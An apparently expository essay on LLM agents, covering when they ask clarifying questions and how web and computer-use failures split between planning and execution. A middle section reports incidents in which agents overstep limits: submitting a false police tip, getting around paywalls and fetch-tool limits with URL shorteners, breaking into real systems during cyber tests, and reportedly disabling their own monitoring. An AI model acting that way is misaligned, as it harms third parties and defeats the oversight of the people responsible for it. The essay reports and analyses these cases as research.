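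The agents also didn't ask more often when a mistake could do more damage, contrary to the rule above. If the loss $L$ from a mistake rises from 10 to 100, the break-even confidence rises from 90% to 99%, so an agent that is 95% sure should now ask. The agents seem to have responded to the gap in the instruction and paid little attention to $L$.

The harness, the software around the model, may partly determine how often the model asks the user questions. One small model asked three times as often in OpenAI's Codex harness as in OpenCode. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* conjectures that an explicit tool for asking the user explains the difference.

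Other tests separate the inclination to ask from the ability to ask well. *ClarEval* (2026) removes the goal or a necessary condition from coding tasks, but its prompt tells the agent to ask if anything is unclear, so a good result wouldn't show that the agent asks unprompted. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), a coding agent questions a simulated client, then has to build the software alone. *SWE-Clar* scores the agent's understanding of the requirements separately from whether the software passes its tests, which makes it possible to identify an agent that asked well but programmed badly.

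### Do questions cost too much?

People delegate tasks to save effort, so an agent that keeps asking questions defeats the purpose. The experiments partly support this objection. The answers made Claude Sonnet 4 more successful, but its average number of steps rose from 65 to 75 when it had to ask. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarification would raise success rates by about 15 percentage points when a task's goal is missing or ambiguous, but would use almost 18,000 more tokens per task when the goal is missing.

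Needless questions can also add up, since most instructions may be clear enough to follow. Suppose 100 of 1,000 instructions lack something important. With moderate encouragement to ask, Claude Sonnet 3.5 would ask about 91 of these and about 216 of the 900 clear ones, so 70% of its questions would be unnecessary. With strong encouragement, Claude Sonnet 4 would ask 82 useful questions and 27 unnecessary ones. Users would probably tolerate the second agent much better, even though it would miss more of the incomplete instructions.

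Better questions reduce the burden too. When required to ask questions, Qwen 3 Coder averaged six per task and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged four, yet they got about the same amount of information. Sonnet explored the code first, then asked about what it couldn't find there. Qwen tended to ask immediately, even for details that were in the code. Sometimes it asked which files to change, got the answer, and searched for the files anyway.

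This favours looking before asking, and asking fewer and better questions, but it doesn't show how annoying users find the questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than a real one. The simulated user is GPT-4o, which interruptions don't inconvenience. A real user may also answer carelessly after ten questions, which would make the questions less useful as well as more annoying.

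Questions also don't help with every kind of gap. *AM-Bench* estimates that clarification would do little to prevent agents from violating constraints. Agents were much worse at respecting constraints when background information was missing than when it was ambiguous, and asking was estimated to reduce this difference by only 0.1 points, to 33.6. Perhaps an agent has no reason to ask about a rule that it doesn't know exists.

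### A tip to the police

In July 2026, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, contained a police tip form. The agent filled it in with an invented sighting and submitted it. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

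The agent's instructions prohibited logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal data and sending anything that could do damage. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". Nobody had written down that the agent shouldn't practise on a police tip line, because most people would understand that already.

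This was an automated test, and the agent may have had nobody to ask. In that case, an agent following the rule has to compare guessing with doing nothing. Doing nothing would have had almost no downside here, because the agent could have chosen a harmless task instead.

The false tip is one of the cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). In others, Claude models worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some reached data that a website offered only to people with an access token or for a fee. Others used URL shorteners to get past the limits of their tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported the same month that its agents had taken routine instructions as wider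 permission than anyone meant. OpenAI thinks this could be "benign" over-persistence but can't yet explain it satisfactorily.

### Misreading, persistence or confusion

The agent may have misread its instructions. That would explain the false tip fairly well, since an agent that treats a list of prohibitions as complete will conclude that it may submit any other form. It would explain the workarounds less well, because a fee is a clear sign that the owner doesn't want to give the data away for free, whatever the instruction says.

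Over-persistence explains those cases better. The agent may notice the restriction but treat it like any other obstacle, such as a broken link. Training could encourage this if the reward depends only on finishing the task, as with the agents that exploited their rewards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a similar explanation for more serious incidents earlier that year, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It blames motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, along with Anthropic's own security failures.

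Those incidents also suggest a third explanation, that the agents misunderstood their situation. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. An agent that believes it is in a simulation may think it is attacking a practice target.

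Anthropic tested this by editing the record of one incident to make it clearer that the situation was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. Confusion can't be the whole explanation in that case, and persistence looks more likely. But the agent had instructions to carry out a cyberattack, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The result also does little to explain why a different model sent a false tip.

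Each explanation has a different remedy. A clearer instruction or a question would help an agent that misread the request, and looking further would help one that misunderstood its situation. An agent that understands a restriction and works around it anyway has to learn to stop.

### What incident reports leave open

An incident report can show that a behaviour is possible, but usually not how common it is. The number of known incidents depends partly on how hard someone looks. Anthropic found the first three break-ins by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but that search missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar or greater severity. Even the wider search doesn't give a useful rate, because most of those transcripts may never have given the model a chance to break in.

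Calculating a rate requires a defined set of attempts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports 43 runs from a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of them, the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations. That rate, about one in five, comes from one model doing a hacking exercise with its usual cyber safeguards switched off, so we can't use it to estimate how often an agent that books restaurants would ignore a limit.

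A single transcript also can't show which part of the instructions mattered. If the rules for Claude Haiku 4.5 had forbidden form submissions, the agent might have left the police page alone, or it might have found another harmful task that the rules didn't mention. To find out, someone would have to run the same task many times on a copy of the page, with and without the extra rule, and compare how often the agent sends a tip.

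## Finding which stage caused a failure

Rerunning a task with one thing changed also helps to explain ordinary failures, such as a photo that never reaches the parents. The assistant may have skipped a step in its plan, or it may have had the right plan and tapped next to the share button. Four comparisons help to tell which:

1. Give the agent a plan that a person has written and checked, as Wang and colleagues did when they supplied perfect sub-goals for RTFM. If the agent still fails, the problem probably lies in carrying out the plan.
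2. Keep the controller the same and give it plans from different sources. A difference in success then comes from the plans.
3. Check the postcondition of each step, which is what must be true of the world once the agent has completed it. The first failed check shows where the run went wrong.
4. Let the agent make a new plan after a failure. If this helps, the first plan probably depended on something that the agent could only find out by trying.

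These comparisons can't attribute every failure to a single stage. Suppose 60% of an agent's plans are right, its controller completes half of the tasks when the plan is right, and a wrong plan always fails. The agent then succeeds 30% of the time. Perfect plans would raise this to 50%, a perfect controller would raise it to 60%, and both together would raise it to 100%. Of the 70 points gained by perfecting both, better plans alone would provide 20 and a better controller alone would provide 30, but the other 20 require both.

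### A park in a drop-down menu

Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, applied all four comparisons to agents that operate websites. In one task, the agent had to find the deals for Great Escape, an amusement park, on the website of its owner, Six Flags. The human-written plan was to go to the park's page and then to its ticket store. The plan from a language model was to open the deals section, select the park and extract the deals.

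To select Great Escape, the agent searched Google but clicked on a result for a different park, Great Adventure. It then opened another Six Flags page and tried three times to choose Great Escape from a drop-down menu, failing each time.

A second call to a language model served as the postcondition checker. It received the sub-goal $g$, the record of actions and the resulting page $s'$, and had to compute

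$$\Phi(g, s') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the effects of } g \text{ hold in } s' \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here it correctly answered 0, because the agent hadn't selected any park. When a sub-goal keeps failing, the system asks for a new plan.

The menu stopped the agent. The click on the wrong park is the most obvious mistake in the record, but the agent moved on from that page. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) first confirms that the agent really failed, then attributes the result to the earliest failure that made the run unsuccessful. By this rule, the controller was at fault.

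The plan may also have contributed. "Go to the park's page" would have let the agent follow a link, whereas "select the park" directed it to a menu it couldn't operate. Either a better controller or a different plan might have prevented the failure. In such cases, *OSReward* (2026) lets annotators give one failed run several labels, for errors of planning, action, perception or memory.

### Correct plans and failed tasks

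Aghzal and colleagues used 104 tasks on live websites from the Mind2Web-Live benchmark. Experts had already marked the points an agent must pass through in each task. The researchers had a language model turn these points into readable plans, then corrected the plans by hand. They tested GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, three inexpensive models from 2025.

With the human-written plans, GPT-5 nano completed every sub-goal in 38.5% of them and succeeded at 36.4% of the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded at 29.2% of the tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 17.3%. So even with a correct plan, the best of the three models failed at more than 60% of the tasks.

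The human plans had 3.04 sub-goals on average. If GPT-5 nano completed each one independently with probability $q$, then

$$q^{3.04} = 0.385, \qquad q \approx 0.73$$

But the sub-goals aren't independent. An agent that can't operate the menus on one website will probably fail at several sub-goals there, and a search with the wrong filter spoils the steps that follow. Suppose every plan had exactly three sub-goals. The agent would have completed about 80% of all sub-goals if each failed plan missed only one, but 38.5% if each failed plan missed all three. The same plan completion rate can therefore come from a controller that fails occasionally on any website, or from one that works on some websites and fails completely on others.

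GPT-5 nano also judged whether the agents had succeeded, which adds more uncertainty. The researchers checked 50 of its final verdicts by hand and agreed with 43. If that sample was typical and all seven errors were failures wrongly accepted as successes, the true success rate would be about 22%. If all seven were missed successes, the rate would be about 50%, and half of the tasks would still fail despite a correct plan.

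Errors by the postcondition checker can do more damage, because its answers determine what the agent does next. After a false "yes", the agent moves on with the step unfinished, and after a false "no", it repeats or replaces a step it has already finished. The researchers agreed with the checker on 41 of 50 checks, or 82%. At that rate, if errors were independent, all the answers in a plan with three checks would be correct only 55% of the time. Some failures that look like poor clicking may therefore have started with a wrong answer from the checker.

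The agents also read each page only as a text list of elements and their attributes. A menu that is easy to use on a screen can be hard to understand in such a list.

### Writing an action or picking it from a list

How the controller has to express an action makes a large difference to the errors it makes. Aghzal and colleagues compared three formats:

| What the model outputs | Invalid actions |
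|---|---|
| The type of action and its target, written out in full | 34% |
| The number of an action on a list of those the page allows | 2% |
| A call to a broader tool, such as "click", "search Google" or "go to this address" | 3% |

A valid action can still be useless. When the model had to pick from the list and couldn't identify the right action, it tended to pick arbitrarily. With the broader tools, it often searched Google or typed in an address, and 32% of the addresses it opened didn't exist. About 17% of its actions were outside the website it was supposed to use. So a model that can't identify the right button may invent one, press a random one or leave the site, depending on the format.

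The researchers also found that 34.2% of GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page. Some of these may have been harmless, since one of the agent's tools saved information without changing the page. But in 10.4% of the failures, the agent repeated the same action more than three times.

Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, describes a common safeguard in which software checks each proposed action against a fixed format and set of rules before executing it. This catches attempts to press a button that doesn't exist, but it can't catch an agent pressing the wrong one. For example, one of Aghzal and colleagues' agents had to filter for the "Safety department" but pressed a button labelled "Safety", which led to a page about the company's safety practices. Aghzal and colleagues suggest letting the controller report that it is unsure or needs a new plan, so that it doesn't have to act on the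 page at every step.

Another way to examine this stage is to compare the agent's planned steps with its actions. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) reports that the two matched 89.9% of the time for an agent that made its whole plan in advance, and 82.5% for the WebArena agent it was compared with. The comparison uses the agent's own plan as the standard, so a bad plan can't cause a mismatch. Sometimes the agent had identified the right element but failed to act on it at the first attempt, and the models didn't always follow the required action format.

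### Formal plans, prose plans and a second plan

To vary the plan, Aghzal and colleagues asked the models to write it either in prose or in PDDL, the formal language that many classical planning programs use. A step in PDDL might be `(filter_by_price "low")`. No planning program was involved here. The language model wrote the steps, along with the preconditions and effects of each. These are the results for GPT-5 nano:

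| | Human plan | PDDL plan | Prose plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-goals per plan | 3.04 | 4.39 | 5.51 |
| Low-level actions per plan | 7.08 | 8.89 | 11.94 |
| Human steps that correspond to exactly one step in the model's plan | – | 67.7% | 60.6% |
| Model's steps that correspond to nothing in the human plan | – | 15.4% | 29.4% |

With the same controller, the human plans worked best, the PDDL plans did only slightly worse, and the prose plans were further behind. The prose plans rarely left out a necessary step, but they added unnecessary ones and assumed details that the website might not have. For example, a prose plan for finding a winter coat included a winter filter and instructions for adjusting the filters if there were no results.

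More detail sometimes helped. When the controller couldn't achieve a human sub-goal, having a model split it into smaller steps made it achievable in 68% of cases for prose and 73% for PDDL. Some failures with human plans may therefore come from steps that were correct but too coarse for this controller.

Switching the plan language to PDDL also gave the postcondition checker the written effects of each step, which may have made sub-goals easier to judge. The judge of the final result didn't receive these effects, so the task success rates are the fairer comparison.

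One round of replanning substantially raised GPT-5 nano's sub-goal completion and task success with both kinds of plan, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gained very little. The model wrote its first plan from the homepage alone and its second after seeing how the website responded. Part of the gain may also come from having a second attempt, and rerunning the old plan would measure that part.

The new plans resembled the human ones less. The share of human steps with an exact counterpart fell from 67.7% to 59.0% for PDDL and from 60.6% to 56.1% for prose. For PDDL, the share of human steps missing from the plan rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. This may be partly an artefact, because the model was prompted to list only the remaining steps if it kept the old plan. Either way, a plan that is less like a person's can work better for the agent.

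This is a problem for tests that score plans without running them. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) suggests that a high planning score with low success points to a fault in execution. But GPT-3's household plans looked right to people, and few would run. A planning score therefore helps identify the cause of a failure only if it reflects what the controller can do.

### Swapping planners and controllers

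In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026) tested three models in every combination of planner and controller on 158 tasks from WebArena, a set of self-contained test websites. Five models working without a separate plan had failed at each of these tasks in all 25 attempts. The table shows the share of tasks that each pair solved at least once in five attempts when the plan was a list of sub-goals.

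| Planner | GPT-4.1 mini as controller | Qwen 2.5-VL as controller | Gemini 2.5 Flash as controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.1% | 5.1% | 10.7% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 5.4% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0% | 3.2% | 5.7% |

The choice of controller mattered more than the choice of planner. The gap between best and worst was 4.8 points for controllers, averaged over planners, and 1.7 points for planners, averaged over controllers. Results also depended on the pairing, as Gemini wrote the best plans for GPT-4.1 mini but the worst ones for itself. The format mattered too. As controller, Qwen solved the most tasks when it was given a checklist of requirements, whichever model had written it.

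These differences amount to a few tasks, since 10.7% is 17 tasks and 5.7% is nine. Some of the successes may also be luck. An agent that solves a task 2% of the time has a 60% chance of failing it 25 times in a row, so the set probably includes tasks that were very hard but not impossible.

Zambrano and colleagues also tested agents that wrote a new plan at every step. With Gemini, this agent solved 9.5% of the tasks at least once, compared with 5.7% for the fixed plan. But on the tasks it could solve, it succeeded in only 39% of its attempts, compared with 53% for the fixed plan. The agents that replanned at every step often got stuck in loops, lost track of their progress or marked sub-tasks as complete too early. Aghzal and colleagues' agents made a new plan only after a failure, which gave them fewer chances to abandon a plan that was working.

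### Where the strongest agents of 2026 fail

All of these web agents ran on small or old models, and models have since become much better at locating things on a screen. In agents that work from screenshots, one model often writes an instruction such as "click the red button", and another turns it into coordinates. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating elements in screenshots of professional software, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives scores of 92.7% for the new model and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a task required ten such clicks and allowed no second attempts, the two models would succeed 47% and 7% of the time. Missed clicks do less harm in real tasks, because an agent can usually notice them and try again.

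Short desktop tasks are now largely solved. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best agent at 90.2% as of August. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) therefore introduced 108 longer tasks, such as filing an expense claim with evidence from emails and bank records. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Epoch AI explains that each task has about 27 checkpoints and that an agent completes the task only if it passes all of them. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed.

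In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best results, with 20.6% of tasks completed and a partial score of 54.8%. Later models do better, although the versions of the test differ:

| Model | Version of OSWorld 2.0 | Partial score | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Original | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Tasks that work offline | 72.6% | not reported |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Modified tasks and grading | 77.9% | 41.7% |

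(The last row comes from a leaderboard by Steel.dev.) The first row also shows that steps are far from independent. If Opus 4.8 had passed each of 27 checkpoints independently with probability 0.548, it would have completed about one task in 11 million. It actually completed a fifth of the tasks, so its failures must be concentrated in particular ones.

The newest models still fail at about half of the professional workflows in another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam. Snorkel AI lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 46.9% on version 1.1. Many of the tasks rely mainly on code or other tools, so the scores measure more than how well the models use a graphical interface. For the web, OpenAI reports 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra on BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online. BrowseComp tests searching more than filling in forms or operating menus, so we can't use this score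 to predict how the model would do on Aghzal and colleagues' tasks.

The strongest agents no longer seem to fail mainly by clicking the wrong thing. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes the failures of the models it tested to losing track of constraints, missing messages that arrive during the task, guessing instead of asking, and skipping checks. The agents spent less than 7% of their effort on detecting and repairing their own errors. However, execution in Aghzal and colleagues' scheme also includes keeping track of the page, which remains difficult.

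An experiment that gave instructions to a more capable model supports the same conclusion. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, gave agents a step-by-step tutorial for each of 360 OSWorld tasks. The tutorials raised the success rate of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model, from 34.5% to 45.6%. The stronger Qwen3.8-27B improved only from 65.7% to 68.2%, so it still failed nearly a third of the tasks. Some tutorials may have been wrong, because people had tested only 110 of them by following the steps, and a language model had written the rest.

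Nguyen and colleagues then let the model propose three actions at each step and choose between them. With tutorials, Qwen3.8-27B succeeded 71.0% of the time. In another version, the model also saw real screenshots of what would happen after each action, up to three steps ahead. This hardly changed its success rate, which was between 70.1% and 72.3%. The researchers found that the model often failed to recognise progress or a finished task even when the screenshot showed it. This is a failure of postcondition checking, so a better plan or a more accurate click would not fix it.

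Robots show a similar pattern. According to *RoboQuest* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol failed most episodes of a test that required searching for and inspecting objects. They carried out the physical skills reliably when the researchers supplied the hidden information, so most failures came from exploring too little or deciding wrongly.

Nearly all of a weaker model's failures can still come from not finding the right interface element. *DSAgentBench* (2026), which tests data analysis on a desktop, attributes 97–98% of open models' failures to grounding. The stronger closed models also failed through errors in code and reasoning, which a model can make only after it gets past the interface. *OSWorld 2.0* takes this into account by labelling a difficulty as untested when a run fails before reaching it.

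Fixing an early stage can therefore change which stage causes the failures. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), language models wrote programs for a robot and revised them after feedback. When DeepSeek V4 had to make the robot hang up a tool, 70% of its first failures came from perception. After two rounds of feedback, the robot got far enough to need a motion planner, and all of the failures then came from the planner rejecting the grasp or path.

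Agents that score well on locating elements may still not know which element the user means. *EgoUseBench* (2026) examined failed runs by four models on website tasks. In its ordinary computer-use setting, 90.2% of the failures occurred because the model didn't match the user's description or picture to the right item. When the request could change during the task, two of the models failed most often by pursuing the wrong target, such as an item the user no longer wanted.
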